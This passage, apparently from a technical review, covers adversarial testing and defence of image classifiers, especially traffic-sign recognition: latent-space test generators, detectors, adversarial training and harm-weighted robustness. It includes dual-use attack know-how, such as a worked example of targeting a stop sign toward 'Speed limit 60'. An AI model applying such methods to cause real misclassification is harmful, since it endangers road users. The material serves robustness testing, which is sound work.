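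To make a test case, the tester chooses a class and draws a random list of numbers between −1 and 1. Projected gradient descent then changes the list instead of the pixels. Each of 20 steps moves every number by 0.05 in the direction that raises the classifier's loss for the chosen class, and no number may end up more than 0.5 from its starting value. The method resembles Song and colleagues' noise search but has no target class.

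The main dataset was GTSRB, which contains photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Speth and colleagues generated 2,000 test cases for each sign, which took about seven minutes in total. An ordinary convolutional network failed on 75.8% of them, meaning it predicted a different sign from the one requested. Every sign had some failures, with rates ranging from 2.6% for "No Entry" to 99.9% for "Bicycles Crossing". The rate for "Stop" was 15.8%.

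| Victim | Failures, random lists | Failures, after the search | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 times |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 times |
| Traffic signs, ordinary network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 times |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 times |

The 75-fold increase is so large partly because random lists almost never fooled that classifier. After the search, more than three quarters of its test cases still revealed no error.

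The paper reports no human labelling test, so some "failures" may be badly drawn signs. Signs with few training pictures tended to have high failure rates, which Speth and colleagues attribute to the classifier. But the autoencoder learned from the same pictures, and with only 270 examples of "Bicycles Crossing", its decoder may have drawn that sign poorly. It is reassuring that the classifier recognised all 43 signs when the team decoded the average list for each one without any search.

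The next step is to group the failures with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of failing lists in the latent space and leaves out isolated ones. A cluster suggests a shared cause, and decoding its centre gives a picture that an engineer can inspect.

To test this, Speth and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training set, choosing pictures with bright surroundings, and trained a new classifier on the result. They calculated where such pictures lie in the latent space and measured the distance from there to each failure cluster as the largest difference in any of the 16 coordinates. For the "No Passing" sign, the new classifier had a cluster of 385 failures at a distance of 0.41, and its centre decoded to a sign with bright surroundings. The original classifier's three clusters were all more than 1.09 away.

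The clusters can reveal a systematic fault if the latent space can represent it. The method didn't work on CIFAR-100 because the autoencoder produced blurred images.

As with the earlier generators, requesting equal numbers of every sign controls only the intended classes. Speth and colleagues report failures only by intended sign, so a tester learns that the classifier sometimes misclassifies "Stop" but not whether it predicts "No Entry" or a speed limit instead. Sorting the failures by predicted sign before clustering them would show which signs never appear among the wrong predictions, and the tester could then run the same search with those signs as targets.

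### A comparison of test generators

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares four tools. DeepHunter and DeepFault alter real pictures directly. DeepHunter applies random changes and keeps those that activate new parts of the network, while DeepFault targets the units most associated with errors. The other two, AdvGAN and SinVAD, use generative models. SinVAD searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

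The team attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures from each of three datasets and measured four things:

- **Faults revealed:** the share of original pictures for which the tool found at least one misclassified version, and the share of all generated pictures that the classifier got wrong.
- **Naturalness:** LPIPS, where lower is better.
- **Diversity:** how much the size of the perturbation varies between pictures.
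- **Efficiency:** seconds per picture.

The table gives the share of original pictures with at least one misclassified version, followed by LPIPS.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepHunter | 71.4% / 0.45 | 72.0% / 0.23 | 34.0% / 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% / 0.17 | 90.0% / 0.61 | 42.6% / 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% / 0.12 | 83.8% / 0.29 | 32.0% / 0.30 |
| SinVAD | 89.0% / 0.29 | 52.3% / 0.56 | 100% / 0.94 |

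The generative tools did best on MNIST, where AdvGAN led on both measures. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault found errors for more pictures, but its changes were much more visible. On ImageNet, AdvGAN did slightly worse than both perturbation tools, and SinVAD's 100% is meaningless because SinVAD produced invalid inputs such as black images.

AdvGAN was the fastest tool on ImageNet, at 60 seconds per picture compared with 540 to 1,080 for the others, but on MNIST it took 15.6 seconds and DeepFault took 0.2. A forward pass takes far less than a second, so AdvGAN's times probably include training, spread over the ten pictures used for timing. The time per picture would be much lower for a tester who needed thousands of pictures.

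None of these criteria measures class coverage. A tool that turned every picture into an "8" would count as diverse if its perturbations varied in size. Counting predicted classes would have exposed SinVAD's failure, since a classifier has to give identical black images the same label. AdvGAN made 1,000 attempts on ImageNet, with one output per picture and a 32% success rate, so it could have reached at most about 320 of the 1,000 classes.

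### Training a detector of attacks

In *DLA* (Dense-Layer-Analysis), Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) ran ordinary and adversarial inputs through the victim and recorded the outputs of its dense layers (layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before). They then trained a second network, the "alarm model", on these outputs to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones.

The training attacks were intended to cover all the wrong classes equally, so that the detector would have examples of every case that might occur in use. The dense layers lead up to the victim's decision, so their activity is likely to depend on the predicted class as well as on whether the input is an attack.

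An invented example shows how uneven attacks could mislead a detector. Suppose the training set has 1,000 ordinary digits, which the victim labels evenly, 100 per digit, and 1,000 attacks, all of which it labels 8. A detector could flag everything labelled 8. It would catch all 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag 100 ordinary digits. Its *F1 score*, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, would be 0.95. If an attacker then spread 1,000 attacks evenly over the ten digits, the same detector would catch only 100 of them and its F1 score would fall to 0.17.

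Sperl and colleagues didn't test whether spreading the attacks across classes helps. The main paper doesn't compare an even training set with an uneven one, report how evenly the attacks were spread, or break down the detector's errors by predicted class. Detectors tested on the same attack method they were trained on had F1 scores of 0.975 to 0.993 on MNIST and 0.727 to 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

The same paper does show that detectors can do worse on attacks unlike those in their training set. On one MNIST network, the detector trained on projected gradient descent scored 0.991 against that method but averaged 0.878 over all six methods tested. Training attacks that miss some predicted classes might cause a similar loss, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do. A direct test would train two detectors on equal numbers of attacks, one set clustered in a few predicted classes and the other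 spread evenly across all of them, and compare how often each detector misses attacks on each class.

### Retraining the classifier

*Adversarial training* teaches a classifier to give attacked pictures their correct labels. It pushes each wrong class's logit down in proportion to that class's probability, just as a gradient attack pushes it up. For the altered cat in the first section, the push is more than five times as strong on the dog logit as on the bird logit. Training only on cats that the classifier mistakes for dogs therefore does little to stop it from mistaking cats for birds.

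Missing classes matter less if the attacks adapt. Once the classifier resists "dog" attacks, a gradient attack may produce "bird" ones instead, and the next round of training can cover those. Dunn and colleagues' generator kept fooling the classifier for 30 rounds because they retrained the generator each time. A fixed set of generated attacks doesn't change, so training on it never covers the missing classes.

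Most research on uneven robustness asks which true classes are easiest to attack, which is a separate question from which wrong classes the attacks reach. Suppose an attacker tries 100 pictures of each animal against two classifiers, and 120 attacks succeed on each:

| Pictures of | A predicts cat | A predicts dog | A predicts bird | B predicts cat | B predicts dog | B predicts bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
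| Cats | – | 30 | 30 | – | 40 | 0 |
| Dogs | 20 | – | 10 | 40 | – | 0 |
| Birds | 20 | 10 | – | 0 | 40 | – |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

Classifier A is twice as vulnerable on cats as on dogs or birds, but its wrong predictions are spread evenly across the three classes. Classifier B is equally vulnerable on all three animals, but no attack makes it predict "bird". Comparing robustness by true class would reveal the problem with A but not the one with B.

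According to *GF-Score* (2026), earlier work found that accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 percentage points between true classes after adversarial training. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured these gaps for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also tried adding an entry to each training label to mark attacked pictures, so that an attacked picture of a cat is labelled 97% "cat" and 3% "attacked".

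| Training | Error, unaltered pictures | Error under attack | Standard deviation between classes, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 94.1% | 4.7 points |
| Adversarial | 32.2% | 70.3% | 15.8 points |
| Adversarial, extra label entry | 26.7% | 32.7% | 15.3 points |

The ordinary classifier looks the fairest only because it fails on nearly everything. Adversarial training helps some classes much more than others. The extra entry more than halved the average error under attack but hardly changed the spread between classes. That drop needs confirmation, because the error rate under attack is surprisingly low, only six points higher than on unaltered pictures. Amerehi and Healy used a single attack method, and a defence can block one method without being robust in general.

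Other researchers change the training objective. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) optimises the weight of each true class along with the classifier, to raise the accuracy of the worst class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) comes closer to class coverage because it works on the whole table of true and predicted classes under attack. It penalises the table's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the table, treated as a matrix, can multiply a vector's length. For classifier B's errors alone, as shares of each row's 100 pictures, the norm is 0.57. It would be 0.40 if each animal's 40 errors split equally between the two wrong classes. This penalty can therefore discourage errors from concentrating in one predicted class, even if the number of errors stays the same.

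True and predicted classes are also linked. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that classes form groups whose members are easily mistaken for one another. If cats and dogs form such a group, making cat images harder to attack will reduce the number of wrong "dog" predictions.

Adversarial training can change which classes the attacks reach. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), an undefended network trained on 200 ImageNet classes gave nearly all perturbed pictures the same wrong label. After adversarial training, the predictions had much higher entropy. The paper shows this only as charts of predicted classes, and the perturbations on the defended networks were probably larger, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the defence. A defender should still measure coverage again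 after retraining, because the old list of easily reached classes may no longer apply.

### Even coverage or likely harm?

A defender with limited time might reasonably object to giving every class equal attention, because some errors are rare and others do little harm. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes this argument against defences that penalise all errors equally, and replaces the equal penalties with a *cost matrix*, a table that gives the harm for each pair of true and predicted class.

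Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, built such a table for traffic signs. Reading "Stop" as a speed limit of 60 or 120 has the highest severity, level 2, because it could cause a serious accident. Reading it as "Danger" has level 0. The levels count as 0, 1 and 10 points, and the risk score is

$$R = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, S_{ij}$$

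where P_ij is the share of all pictures that show sign i and that the classifier labels j, and S_ij is the number of points for that error.

The ratings can change which classifier looks better. Under projected gradient descent, VGG16 kept 56.8% accuracy on 6,315 pictures and EfficientNetB0 kept 55.5%. But VGG16 made 195 level 2 errors and 1,522 level 1 errors, compared with 118 and 1,497 for EfficientNetB0. VGG16's risk score is therefore 0.55 and EfficientNetB0's is 0.42, which makes EfficientNetB0 safer despite its slightly lower accuracy. EfficientNetB0 made fewer errors at both harmful levels, so this ranking doesn't depend on the choice of 10 points for a level 2 error.

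Following the real distribution of errors also has advantages. Physical attacks may produce very few wrong labels. In simulations of an infrared display on a stop sign, *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) found at most two for one of its classifiers. Concentrating on the most vulnerable inputs can also save time. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) attacked every training picture once, ran adversarial training only on those most prone to attack, and reached comparable robustness 2 to 3.5 times faster. However, it selected pictures rather than classes, and some class could have become less robust even though average robustness was comparable.

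Observed frequencies are a good guide to accidental errors but a poor one to an attacker who chooses the target. Take an invented set of results for attacks on a stop sign:

| Target | Success when targeted | Severity points | Expected harm per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go right | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Danger | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Speed limit 60 | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Speed limit 120 | 4% | 10 | 0.4 |

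An untargeted test on stop signs would probably produce mostly images classified as "Go right", and the tester might conclude that attacks on stop signs are common but harmless. An attacker who wants a crash would aim for "Speed limit 60". Weighting the untargeted results by harm wouldn't reveal the danger either, because a class with no recorded attacks adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight.

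Harm ratings also involve guesswork. Gao and colleagues give a rating of 0 to reading "Stop" as "Go right" in one dataset, but 1 to reading it as "Front or Right" in another, although a car that misses a stop sign could cause an accident in either case. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) describes its own costs as arbitrary but plausible, and notes that if the cost of missing one class becomes extreme, the classifier will always predict that class. A zero is particularly risky in a method such as *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which assumes that an attacker has no significant reason to cause an error with zero cost.

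The best compromise for testing is probably to give every target class a minimum number of attempts, then spend the rest where the harm would be greatest. Suppose a tester can run 1,000 attacks that try to get "Stop" classified as another sign. Split evenly over the other 42 signs, that is about 24 attempts each, and if all 24 fail for a sign, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate for that sign is below 12%. Giving 100 attempts to each of the eight speed limits would lower the bound for those signs to 3%, but leave only about six attempts for each remaining sign and raise the bound there to 40%. With a shared generator such as MAN, extra attempts take little enough computation that the tester can often give every class a useful minimum.

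The case for training on attacks spread evenly across classes is stronger for a detector, because it could learn to rely on the predicted class if the attacks cluster in a few classes. The defender can still account for harm after training by setting a lower alarm threshold when the victim classifier predicts a dangerous class, such as a high speed limit.
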